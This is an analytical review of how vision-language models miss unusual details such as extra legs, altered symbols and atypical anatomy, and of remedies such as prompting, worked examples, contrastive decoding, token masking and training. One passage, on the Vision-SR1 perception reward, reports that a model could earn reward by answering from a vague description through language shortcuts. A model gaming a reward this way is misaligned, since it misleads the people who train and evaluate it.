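*SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on optical illusions with content hidden in a larger picture. The models missed the content at full resolution but found it after the researchers shrank the image. Shrinking removes detail, so the original picture must have contained the necessary information. *SemVink* attributes the failure to fine background detail that draws attention away from the overall shape. A model can therefore fail to see something present in the pixels even when it has no obvious prior about what the hidden content should be.

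CounterCount also contains evidence of weak perception. Models averaged only 66% accuracy on unaltered currency symbols, even though the usual number of lines was the right answer, and 54% on altered ones. Most of the errors on altered symbols probably have little to do with priors, since the models also did badly on the unaltered ones. They may not have known the usual number of lines in a symbol such as the Nigerian naira, or they may not have been able to distinguish the lines.

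On CounterCount's original images, accuracy stayed between 76% and 100% and didn't decline as the number of parts rose. Recall would produce this pattern, because remembering that a spider has eight legs is no harder than remembering that a bird has two. On the counterfactual images, however, accuracy was much lower with seven or more parts than with two. The prior alone doesn't obviously explain why the larger numbers were so much harder.

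Still, some models count well but fail on animals. In a later test by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 84.72% on the altered chess sets but 4.76% on animals with an extra leg. It could evidently count dozens of chess pieces and notice that one was missing, despite a strong prior about the usual number, so an inability to count can't explain its failure on the animals. But the legs may be harder to see, because they overlap and look alike, while chess pieces are separate and stand in a regular grid.

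### When weak evidence meets a strong prior

A model could also see the fifth leg imperfectly and be right, by its own expectations, to answer "four". Bayes' rule gives the odds that a dog has five legs after looking at the picture:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence,

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the dog has five legs than if it has four.

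The probe on LLaVA-OneVision-S's encoder classified 95.26% of the pictures correctly. If it is equally accurate on four-legged and five-legged animals, it is about 20 times (95.26/4.74) as likely to output "five" for a five-legged animal as for a four-legged one. If one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs, an output of "five" raises the odds of five legs to only 20 to 999, so "four" is still about 50 times as likely to be correct. For "five" to be the better answer, the visual evidence would have to be accurate about 99.9% of the time.

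A probe doesn't face this problem because it is trained on a set in which five-legged animals are common. A VLM is trained on pictures in which they are extremely rare, and the question doesn't indicate that the test is different. The probe can therefore score 95% while the model almost always answers "four", even if the model has no special tendency to disregard images.

This account would also explain why models so often answer correctly on colour despite the prior. A large blue area is overwhelming evidence against a red strawberry, but a thin fifth leg behind four others is weaker evidence against the usual number of legs. The account also fits the results for GPT-5, since a missing chess piece leaves a clear gap on the board. However, none of these experiments tested it directly, and it doesn't explain why LLaVA-OneVision-S also did badly on rectangles.

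If the account is right, a model that sees well should do better when warned that altered pictures are common. The labelled examples and the hint about unusual legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on VLMBias animals from 9.52% to 60.81%, but barely raised o4-mini's. GPT-4.1 may therefore have seen many of the extra legs before and left them out of its answers, although it could also have copied the number from the five-legged example. o4-mini still gave mostly wrong answers after the hint, which looks much more like a failure to see or count.

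## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Telling a model to look carefully raises its accuracy on counterfactual images by about 2 to 4 points. Giving large models worked examples can raise it by 20 points or more, but can also make them worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals. Changing how a model chooses its words or how it is trained might help more, but there is less evidence for this on counterfactual images.

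### Instructions

Vo and colleagues tried two additions to the counting questions in VLMBias. Telling models to rely on the visible image instead of prior knowledge raised mean accuracy by 1.87 points, to 18.92%. Asking them in a follow-up message to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70 points, to 19.75%. Double-checking helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by just over 4 points each, and o4-mini by only 0.36. It could also make a model abandon correct answers, but Vo and colleagues did not test the prompts on a matching set of ordinary images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

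In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that "some images are digitally altered" and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. The warning had little effect on the original images. But people given the same warning scored 97.8%, 44 points higher than the models.

### Worked examples

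A user can also put solved examples in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a Princeton study, tested this on five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another.

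The main test had 650 original and 510 counterfactual images. Google's Gemini generated both kinds, so the counterfactuals didn't stand out as the only generated images. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept an image only if both gave that answer and found no flaws. Of the candidate counterfactuals for counting, 36.4% passed.

Each prompt contained between 0 and 32 examples, each with an image, a question and the correct answer. The team balanced the examples so that every possible answer appeared about equally often, which kept a model from raising its score by repeating the most common answer. Where possible, half of the examples were counterfactual. The team drew ten sets for each number of examples and averaged the results.

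With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 points on originals. The 32B version's accuracy rose 15.1 points on counterfactual images but fell 1.6 points on originals. The table shows the changes by task, in points.

| Task | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, original | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
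| Animal colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Object direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The published average gain of 27.2 points for the 235B model on counterfactual images doesn't match its gains on the five individual tasks, which average about 23 points whether the tasks are weighted equally or by number of images. The model clearly improves, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

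Examples helped some models much more than others. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on counterfactual leg counts rose from 21.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B gained only 1.0 and 0.6 points on leg counting, averaged over original and counterfactual images. Yet both counted plain circles correctly more than 80% of the time when given 16 examples of that task. Small models also benefited less. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 8B became 11.5 points less accurate at judging direction in counterfactual images.

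Accuracy also depends on which examples are chosen. Gemma-4 31B averaged 76.4% on all leg-counting images with 16 examples, but the standard deviation across the ten sets of examples was 15.8 points, so testing a single set could easily give a misleading impression of how well the method works. Prompts with many images also need more memory and slow the model down.

### Do examples reveal an ability or announce oddities?

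The Princeton team argues that the examples reveal an ability the model already had. A few examples shouldn't help much if the model can't count legs, so if they are enough to correct a leg count, the model could presumably count legs before, and its prior was overriding the count.

The team tested the second half of this argument with pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which VLMs often miscount even without a misleading prior. Examples didn't reliably teach the model to count. They raised accuracy for some numbers of shapes and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

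But the examples may also raise the model's prior for odd animals. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, visual evidence that favoured five legs by 20 to 1 couldn't outweigh a prior of 999 to 1 against them. If four and five legs are equally common in the examples, a model could reasonably assign them equal probability in the next picture. The same evidence then makes "five" 20 times as likely as "four". The model would answer correctly far more often without seeing or counting any better.

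The team's control experiments on Qwen3-VL 32B help separate these explanations. All scores below are for leg counting on original and counterfactual images combined, and only the 16 examples in the prompt differ.

| Examples in the prompt | Leg-counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming traffic signs' shapes | 25.2% |
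| Naming plain shapes' colours | 20.2% |

The colour examples raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, even though they included animals in the wrong colour, so a general hint that animals may look odd is evidently not enough. Examples of counting plain shapes, which have no usual number and so give no such hint, raised accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 22.3 for the standard examples. About half of the gain therefore doesn't require any odd animals.

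The other half could come from the model learning that unusual leg counts are common in this test, or from it seeing what counts as a leg. A run with examples showing only ordinary animals would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report one. If those examples improved counterfactual accuracy as much as the mixed examples did, the model couldn't be relying on a hint about unusual leg counts.

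VLMBias provides some evidence that such a hint matters. When Vo and colleagues gave the models two labelled examples without the hint about unusual legs, accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27% for GPT-4.1, but only from 0.18% to 1.84% for o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's replies contained doubts about the labels. Describing the labels as verified raised its accuracy only to 2.57%.

The Princeton team blames the weak results in VLMBias on too few examples and too little variety in the answers. That may be why o4-mini failed, but GPT-4.1 improved with the same two examples. Adding the hint to the examples with verified labels raised GPT-4.1's score by another 37 points, so explicitly stating that the count was odd helped this model more than the examples did. The statement was true for every animal in the test, but it would be false for an ordinary dog and would probably cause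 errors.

### When does the loss on ordinary images matter?

Under both explanations, examples make the model rely less on the usual answer. This hurts performance when the model can't read the image reliably. Counting legs is hard for these models, and with examples both large Qwen3-VL models lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals. They lost nothing on signs, whose shapes they read well.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often unusual images occur. Suppose that a share r of the images is atypical, and that a remedy gains g points on those images and loses l points on the rest. Overall accuracy changes by rg − (1 − r)l, which is positive only if

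r > l/(g + l).

For leg counting with Qwen3-VL 235B, g is 29.4 and l is 6.3, so the examples would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the animals were atypical. If only 1% were, the examples would lower it by 5.9 points. A user who cares mainly about the rare cases, such as someone checking livestock for birth defects, might still accept that loss.

### Subtracting the prior

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses its answer. The model computes the probability of each possible next word twice, with and without the image, and favours words that the image made more likely. A common formula for the score of a word y is

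score(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | image, question) − α log p(y | question),

where α sets the strength of the correction. The scores are then converted back into probabilities that add up to one. With α = 1, this amounts to squaring the probability with the image, dividing by the probability without it and rescaling.

The table gives invented probabilities for a picture of a five-legged dog and the question "How many legs does this animal have?"

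| Answer | With image | Without image | Squared and divided | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Five | 30% | 5% | 1.80 | 74% |
| Two | 10% | 35% | 0.03 | 1% |

The image made "five" six times as likely and left "four" unchanged, so the answer switches to "five".

The method can also backfire, because without the image the model doesn't know that the animal is a dog. If recognising the dog raises "four" from 60% to 98% and lowers "five" from 5% to 1%, contrastive decoding treats this change as visual evidence and increases the odds of "four" over "five" from 98:1 to about 800:1. Subtracting the answer without the image removes expectations that come from the question but not those that come from recognising the subject, which is a serious limitation for neutral questions like those in VLMBias.

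*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) contrasts the real image with a different image instead of a missing one. The method relies on language priors staying the same from image to image. Subtracting the words plausible with the other image from those plausible with the real one should therefore remove the words that come from the priors and leave those that only the real image supports.

For a five-legged dog, the result would depend on the second image. An ordinary cat also suggests "four", so subtracting its answer could weaken the prior, but a bird suggests "two", and subtracting that would make "four" seem even better supported by the dog image. V and T also don't separate cleanly for ordinary images, because "four" is both what a normal dog shows and what the prior suggests. Running the model on two inputs also roughly doubles the computation.

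### Cropping and masking

Automatic cropping removes the surroundings before the model answers. For the altered logos in VLMBias, Vo and colleagues used LangSAM, a program that finds an object from a text description. LangSAM marks the logo's pixels, the researchers cut out that region, and the VLM answers the original question about the cut-out.

The large gain from removing backgrounds in VLMBias includes results on images that the researchers redrew with code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cropping. When o4-mini could crop images itself, it gained only 1.9 points. A cropping program can make mistakes, such as cutting off the extra stripe, and cropping can also hurt performance on ordinary images, as it did when LLaVA-OneVision-S saw only the lower half of each animal.

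The Princeton team tried a more selective method that leaves the picture intact but blocks some of its visual tokens inside the model. A tool called LatentLens matches each token to words with a similar meaning. If a token from a picture of a three-legged peacock matches "peacock", the team stops the model from attending to that token while it generates the answer. Tokens that match only "leg" stay available.

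This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3% over both kinds of image. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%, so the gain depended on which tokens the team hid. On original images, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 63.5%, so the gain on counterfactual images must have been larger than 14.2 points. Colour-naming accuracy rose by 15.0 points overall but fell by 2.4 on originals. The benchmark supplied the name of each subject, but in practical use the model would have to identify the subject first.

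### Training on counterfactual pairs

Training can change the model's habits instead of correcting them one prompt at a time. The simplest approach is to train on pairs of images with the same question and different answers. For an ordinary dog and its five-legged counterpart, the training loss is

L = −log p("four" | original) − log p("five" | counterfactual).

A model that recognises a dog in both pictures but doesn't examine the legs gives the same probabilities for both. Its lowest possible loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which it gets by giving "four" and "five" 50% each. To get below that, it has to find a difference between the pictures.

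The model can use any difference to tell the two images apart, including traces of editing if the developer edited only the counterfactual image. Editing both images and varying the number of added and removed legs would make such shortcuts less useful. But if half the dogs in training have five legs, the model may learn that such dogs are common and start miscounting the legs of ordinary dogs, which is the same trade-off as with balanced examples.

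### Rewarding the model for what it sees

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, gives answer i the weight (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where rᵢ is that answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

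This is a problem when a model's prior is strong. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), which compares several such methods on small Qwen3-VL models, samples eight answers per question. The five models originally tested in VLMBias were correct on about 2% of altered animals. At that rate, eight independent attempts would include at least one correct answer for only about 15% of the animals. The true share would probably be lower, since models tend to repeat the same wrong answer.

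*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) introduces Vision-SR1, a method that adds a separate reward for perception. The model first describes the image and then reasons towards an answer. The same model also tries to answer the question from the description alone, and the description earns a reward if that answer is correct.

The paper reports that this makes the model less likely to answer through language shortcuts, but warns that better accuracy may sometimes come from exploiting such shortcuts more effectively. For example, a model asked to count a dog's legs could describe the image as "a brown dog on a lawn", answer "four" from that description, and earn the reward, even though the description doesn't mention legs. If the dog had five legs, the same description would lead to a wrong answer and no reward. A perception reward therefore discourages recall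 only if recall gives the wrong answer for some of the training images.

Reinforcement learning may mainly improve how a model uses the visual information it already encodes. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained VLM agents in four environments and probed them for visual information. Probe accuracy rose in the language model's layers but stayed fairly stable in the vision encoder. The language model's attention to the visual tokens also increased. If the same holds for images of animals, this kind of training could help when the encoder detects a fifth leg but the language model doesn't use that information. It could not help when the encoder misses the leg. However, the experiments tested agents' tasks, not conflicts between images and priors.

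### Do the gains carry over to other changes?

A model that learns to count extra legs might still misread a logo, so a good test of any training method would use kinds of change that were left out of training. A developer could train on animals with added legs, then test on missing legs, altered flags and wrong colours. Testing only on new animals with added legs would not show whether the model had become better at using visual details in general or only at counting extra legs.

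Results with in-context examples give some reason to doubt that training on one task would help with others. Examples of counting plain shapes helped Qwen3-VL 32B count legs, but examples of naming signs' shapes or plain shapes' colours made it worse at counting legs. The benefit carried over to a new subject when the task stayed the same, but mostly didn't carry over to a different task. This evidence is only suggestive, because training changes the weights and might generalise better.

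Vo and colleagues also tested three models trained to point at objects: Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B. These models can mark the coordinates of each leg before giving a number. For Moondream, the researchers counted the coordinates it returned, which makes it harder for the model to fall back on the usual number. The table compares their average accuracy on VLMBias with that of the five main models.

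| Domain | Five main models | Three pointing models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 56.35% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 15.22% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 50.28% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 32.06% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 38.69% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 53.37% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 6.15% |

The pointing models' advantage is large for animals and flags, small for logos and chess pieces, and negative for patterned grids. Among these models, Moondream scored 74.36% on animals and 1.79% on game boards, while Molmo-7B-D scored 45.79% and 60.71%. Pointing seems to help most when the items are easy to mark one by one, but these models also differ from the main five in size, design and training data.

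The two Molmo models can answer with or without pointing, and they pointed for only about half of the questions. When the question began with "Count" rather than "How many", they pointed 63% of the time, up from 39%, and their accuracy was 45.29%, up from 29.49%. Molmo-72B was right on 90.11% of the animal questions where it pointed. It may have pointed more often when the animal's legs were easy to see, so forcing it to point every time might not produce the same accuracy. The check on original images covered only the five main models, so it doesn't show whether pointing lowers accuracy on ordinary animals.

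## Are counterfactual images a fair test of robustness?

Counterfactual images are a fair test of whether a model reports what a picture shows when the picture contradicts a familiar fact. They are much less useful for estimating how often a model will make errors in practice, because few photographs contain such contradictions. Models make similar errors on real medical images of unusual anatomy, so the problem isn't limited to generated pictures. There is less direct evidence from driving and factory inspection.

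### Is it reasonable to answer "four"?

Because five-legged dogs are so rare, a model that answers "four" may be making a sensible bet. Let r be the share of dogs with five legs, and e the probability of misreading four legs as five or five as four. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reading of "five" is correct is

r(1 − e) / (r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e).

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one dog in 10,000 has five legs and the model misreads 1% of pictures. Among a million dogs, it would read "five" for 99 of the 100 five-legged dogs and 9,999 of the ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its "five" readings would be correct. If it misread one picture in a million instead, about 99% would be correct.

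The probability is above one half exactly when r is greater than e, so a model should trust a reading of "five" when five-legged dogs are more common than misreadings. The probe on LLaVA-OneVision-S's encoder is 95% accurate, and a model with that accuracy should answer "five" only if more than about 5% of the dogs it sees have five legs.

The same calculation applies to rare conditions in medicine. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a frequency of about one in 10,000 for situs inversus, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs, and one in 500 for horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. If a reader with a 1% error rate reported one of these conditions, the report would be correct about 1% of the time for situs inversus and 17% of the time for horseshoe kidney.

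This argument justifies the model's answer only if the model reads images poorly. People also know that dogs have four legs, yet they answered correctly for 97.5% of the counterfactual images in CounterCount, so the images must contain enough evidence to outweigh knowledge of the usual number. A model that saw the extra part as clearly as people do would have no good reason to leave it out of its count.

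A model could also look at the picture more than once. If three looks each had a 1% error rate, made independent errors and all gave "five", the probability of five legs would rise from one in 10,000 to 99%. In practice, extra looks would help less because errors on the same picture are rarely independent, since a shadow mistaken for a leg will probably be mistaken for one again.

#### What should a warning change?

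Warning a model that some images are altered raises r, so the model should accept an unusual reading more readily. If it interprets "some" as one image in ten, it should follow any reading with an error rate below 10%. The warning in CounterCount raised accuracy on counterfactual images to only 53.8%. Either the models misread many of the pictures or they didn't adjust enough for the warning.

Mayer and colleagues tried two such prompts on eight models. In the first, they told the models that the image might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy. This raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points for seven of the models and lowered it by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. In the second, they told the models to answer solely from the image, "ignoring population biases", which brought no improvement. If a model could see the anomaly and was only giving the statistically likelier answer, the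 second prompt should have changed that answer.

The researchers also misled models into expecting atypical anatomy. The models then failed on typical images, which they had previously handled better than atypical ones. Strong visual evidence should have outweighed a misleading hint, whether it suggested typical or atypical anatomy.

The "unsure" option provides weaker evidence. Leading models chose it for 3.1% of typical images and 2.5% of atypical ones. If they had detected a conflict between the image and their priors, they should have chosen "unsure" more often for atypical images. However, a model with a very strong prior could detect the conflict and still give the usual answer.

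#### A question about this dog

Someone who provides a picture and asks "How many legs does this animal have?" is asking about the animal pictured, since they wouldn't need a picture to ask how many legs dogs usually have. The rarity of five-legged dogs still matters, because an apparent extra leg could be a misreading of the image.

People may also be more likely to ask for a count when something looks odd. If they were 100 times as likely to ask about a five-legged dog as about an ordinary one, such dogs would make up about 1% of the questions instead of 0.01%. A reading of "five" with a 1% error rate would then be right about half the time.

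The most probable answer isn't always the most useful one. A surgeon would probably prefer a false alarm about a fused kidney, which someone can check, to a report that misses a real one. A model's answer can also express uncertainty, for example "There seems to be a fifth leg, which would be unusual." Accuracy scores based on a single number give no credit for this.

### Do models fail on real images too?

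Most counterfactual benchmarks use generated or edited pictures because suitable photographs are hard to find. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* that camels, for example, usually appear in deserts in naturally collected photographs. Their benchmark, ContraSense, therefore uses generated scenes such as a burning ice cube or a boat in a bathroom. Five people checked 18,000 candidate images with captions, and the final set has 4,698 questions. The best closed-source model scored about 60%, compared with 96.04% for people.

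The high human score suggests the pictures are clear, but models could still be more sensitive than people to flaws in generated images. The code-drawn images in VLMBias avoid such flaws, but they aren't ordinary photographs, so real photographs of unusual subjects are a better check.

AdversarialAnatomyBench, from Mayer and colleagues, has 100 real images of atypical anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, including photographs, X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and ultrasound images. The questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The researchers removed markings that could reveal the answer.

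Across 25 VLMs, accuracy averaged 71% on the typical images and 28% on the atypical ones. Three medical students scored 91.2% on the typical images and 83.0% on the atypical ones. The atypical images were therefore somewhat harder for people too, but the students' accuracy fell by only 8 points, compared with 43 for the models.

When the models were wrong, they often gave the usual answer. They answered "five" 74% of the time for patients with extra fingers, and "two" 96% of the time for patients whose kidneys had fused into one. The bias rate averaged about 59% over the 25 models, and the usual answer was about twice as common as the correct one.

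Real images make it harder to isolate the cause of an error. An edited pair can show the same dog with four legs and with five, but the typical and atypical scans come from different patients and may differ in other ways. The two groups had similar average image quality, and the gap remained when the researchers degraded the images. Some images may have been in the models' training data, since they came from public sources, but that should have raised the scores.

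Accuracy falls sharply both on generated pairs, which control for differences between subjects, and on real images, which have no flaws from an image generator. Neither those differences nor those flaws are likely to explain most of the errors.

Some detailed findings also carry over from generated images to real ones. Giving GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro more or less time to reason changed their accuracy on atypical anatomy by only 1 to 4 points, similar to the small gain from thinking mode in CounterCount. Model size mattered less than in CounterCount. Accuracy on typical anatomy rose from 71.0% with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 78.0% with the 235-billion-parameter version, but accuracy on atypical anatomy rose only from 25.0% to 25.9%.

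#### Everyday oddities

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) contains 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit, mostly from forums where people post things that look wrong, confusing or unsafe. Of these, 309 contain an anomaly, such as an object in the wrong place or a break in a pattern. Eight models had to describe any anomalies they found.

GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of about 57% when it reasoned in several steps. F1 combines the share of reported anomalies that are real with the share of real anomalies that the model reports. GPT-4o also judged whether each model's description matched the correct one, which may have favoured its own answers. However, it agreed with human judgments on 90% of a small sample.

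The models often had the knowledge they needed. When the researchers told them what the anomaly was, all eight could explain why it was unusual more than 80% of the time. They were worse at detecting it themselves, and missing objects were among the hardest anomalies to detect. Similarly, CounterCount found that models overlook removed parts more often than added ones.

GPT-4o found surprising anomalies more often than mild ones, the opposite of what a simple account based on priors would predict. But the prompt asked for anomalies, which implied that the image contained one, and very strange objects may also be easier to notice. *CAVE* is evidence that VLMs miss anomalies in real photographs, but not that they give the usual answer to neutral questions about those photographs. It also tested much older models than the current ones.

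### Do these errors predict failures in use?

Tests on medical images provide the best evidence that VLMs also miss unusual facts in images that matter to people. But a wrong answer about anatomy doesn't always lead to a wrong clinical decision, and there is less evidence about road signs and factory defects.

#### Medical images

Chen and colleagues introduced CDH-Bench with the hypothetical example of a model that reports five fingers on an X-ray of a six-fingered hand. Mayer and colleagues have now measured this kind of error on real images, but they caution that their results don't directly show that models do worse at clinically relevant tasks when patients have atypical anatomy.

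Their own follow-up justifies this caution. They wrote a small set of questions about clinical decisions in which the right decision depended as directly as possible on the anatomy. On these questions, all three models they tested were much more accurate on atypical than typical anatomy, the reverse of the main result.

The models' reasoning suggested they weren't reading the anatomy any better. They tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for atypical patients and wrong for typical ones. Their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignored the image. So the models still made poor use of the image, but which patients this harmed depended on the question. The set was small and the results were sensitive to wording, so this is only preliminary evidence.

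Models can also fall back on anatomical knowledge when the anatomy is normal but the image is rotated or flipped. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated and flipped real CT slices and asked models yes/no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They prompted the models to rely on the image rather than on anatomical knowledge. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus Pro all scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

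On left/right questions, GPT-4o's answers agreed with the image 50.6% of the time and with standard anatomy 75.7% of the time. GPT-4o scored over 85% when the organs were marked with letters and the questions named the letters instead of the organs. The letters alone don't explain the improvement, because no model passed 60% when the organs had markers but the questions still named the organs.

Some of the left/right errors may come from the medical convention that "right" means the patient's right, which stays the same when someone flips the picture. GPT-4o may have partly followed that convention despite the instruction. Wolf and colleagues also warn about situs inversus, but they didn't test patients with the condition. Mayer and colleagues did, and most models put the tip of the heart on the usual side, although the benchmark has only four atypical images for that question.

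#### Road signs and driving

The Princeton study *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* included altered traffic signs, such as a stop sign changed from an octagon to a diamond, but naming a sign's shape doesn't test driving. A driver should still stop at a diamond-shaped stop sign, so a model that recognises the sign but calls it an octagon might still choose the right action. An altered speed limit would be a more relevant test, because misreading it could make the car drive at the wrong speed.

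*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested 12 VLMs on questions about real driving scenes. Its benchmark, DriveBench, includes clean images, images with 15 types of corruption such as fog and lens obstruction, and a condition with no image. The models performed about as well with no image as with a clean one, and they mentioned a corruption only when the prompt asked about it.

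One reason is that driving datasets are unbalanced. In the dataset that DriveBench builds on, "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of questions about what the car would do next. Xie and colleagues rebalanced those answers for DriveBench but still attribute much of the apparent robustness to uneven data and weak scoring methods.

These measured evaluation failures give reason to doubt that a model with a good score used the image, but they don't show how a model would respond to an altered sign. Lin and colleagues suggest that models might misjudge traffic lights in unusual lighting because they associate red with stopping and green with going. This concern is plausible, but ContraSense doesn't test driving decisions.

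#### Defect inspection

This problem seems likely to arise in quality inspection, since a defect makes a product look different from usual. Chen and colleagues list inspection among the areas where the problem matters, but CDH-Bench contains no inspection task. *RobustMAD* (2026) introduces a benchmark for small models that could run inside a factory, and describes thorough robustness tests in this area as severely lacking.

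In one case, *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested three models on a chipped glass bottle after showing them a normal one for reference. Each model assigned a probability of at least 96.8% to the correct answer, that the item had a defect. A false description denying the chip lowered that probability from 98.8% to 10.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.8% to 17.6% for Clef. For the third model, d3, the probability fell only to 87.5%, and it still gave the right answer.

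This is one example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. It also has a different cause from the errors on five-legged dogs. All three models detected the chip without the description, so the false description caused the two failures, not an expectation that bottles are intact. A factory could face this problem if it gave the model an inspector's notes or an old report with the picture. Testing whether a model's expectations make it miss defects would require neutral questions about many defects, including missing parts that the model expects to be there.

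### Do OOD scores and counterfactual scores rank models alike?

Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to which models do best on counterfactual images, but it isn't the same as OOD accuracy. A model's score on typical scans, for example, doesn't measure how well it handles sketches or fog.

The scores from AdversarialAnatomyBench show how much rankings can change even between two sets of real images. The table lists six of the 25 models, with their ranks among all 25.

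| Model | Typical anatomy | Rank | Atypical anatomy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 1 | 25.0% | 17 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 2 | 18.0% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 6 (tied) | 40.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 8 | 43.9% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 20 | 40.8% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 23 | 37.0% | 5 |

Across all 25 models, the published scores on typical and atypical anatomy have a rank correlation of −0.04, so a model's rank on one does not help predict its rank on the other. Noise may hide a weak relationship, because there are only 100 images of each kind and many of the atypical scores are close together.

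In an especially clear case, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 24 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on typical anatomy but 13 points lower on atypical anatomy. The larger version also did worse on the counterfactual images in CounterCount and PriVE-Bench. Perhaps the smaller version has learned less about what is usual, so it is misled less often.

CDH-Bench shows a similar mismatch. On its yes/no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest accuracy of eight models on the original images and the highest on the counterfactual ones. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.51 for yes/no questions and −0.19 for multiple choice. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and Gemini may favour answering "no", so its yes/no scores are hard to interpret.

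OOD accuracy could be even less closely related to counterfactual accuracy, because a strong prior may help with one and hurt the other. But a better vision encoder should improve both, so the relationship could also be closer.

Some of the degraded scans used by Mayer and colleagues also show unusual anatomy, so they combine both kinds of change. The gap between typical and atypical anatomy persisted in the degraded scans, so it isn't limited to clean images. But this doesn't show whether the models that performed best on degraded images also performed best on unusual anatomy.

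A study of that question would need to test the same models on four versions of each subject, for example a photograph of an ordinary dog, a photograph of a five-legged dog, and a sketch of each. Asking the same question about all four images would separate the drop in accuracy caused by the change in style from the drop caused by the extra leg.

The researchers would also need to measure the two losses against separate sets of ordinary photographs. If they subtracted both the sketch score and the five-legged score from the same baseline, a model that scored high on the baseline by chance would appear to lose more on both, which would make the two losses look related even if they weren't.

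Such a study would also need many models. With 25, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 or below about -0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Models from the same family often share training data and make similar mistakes, so 25 models from a few developers would provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones.
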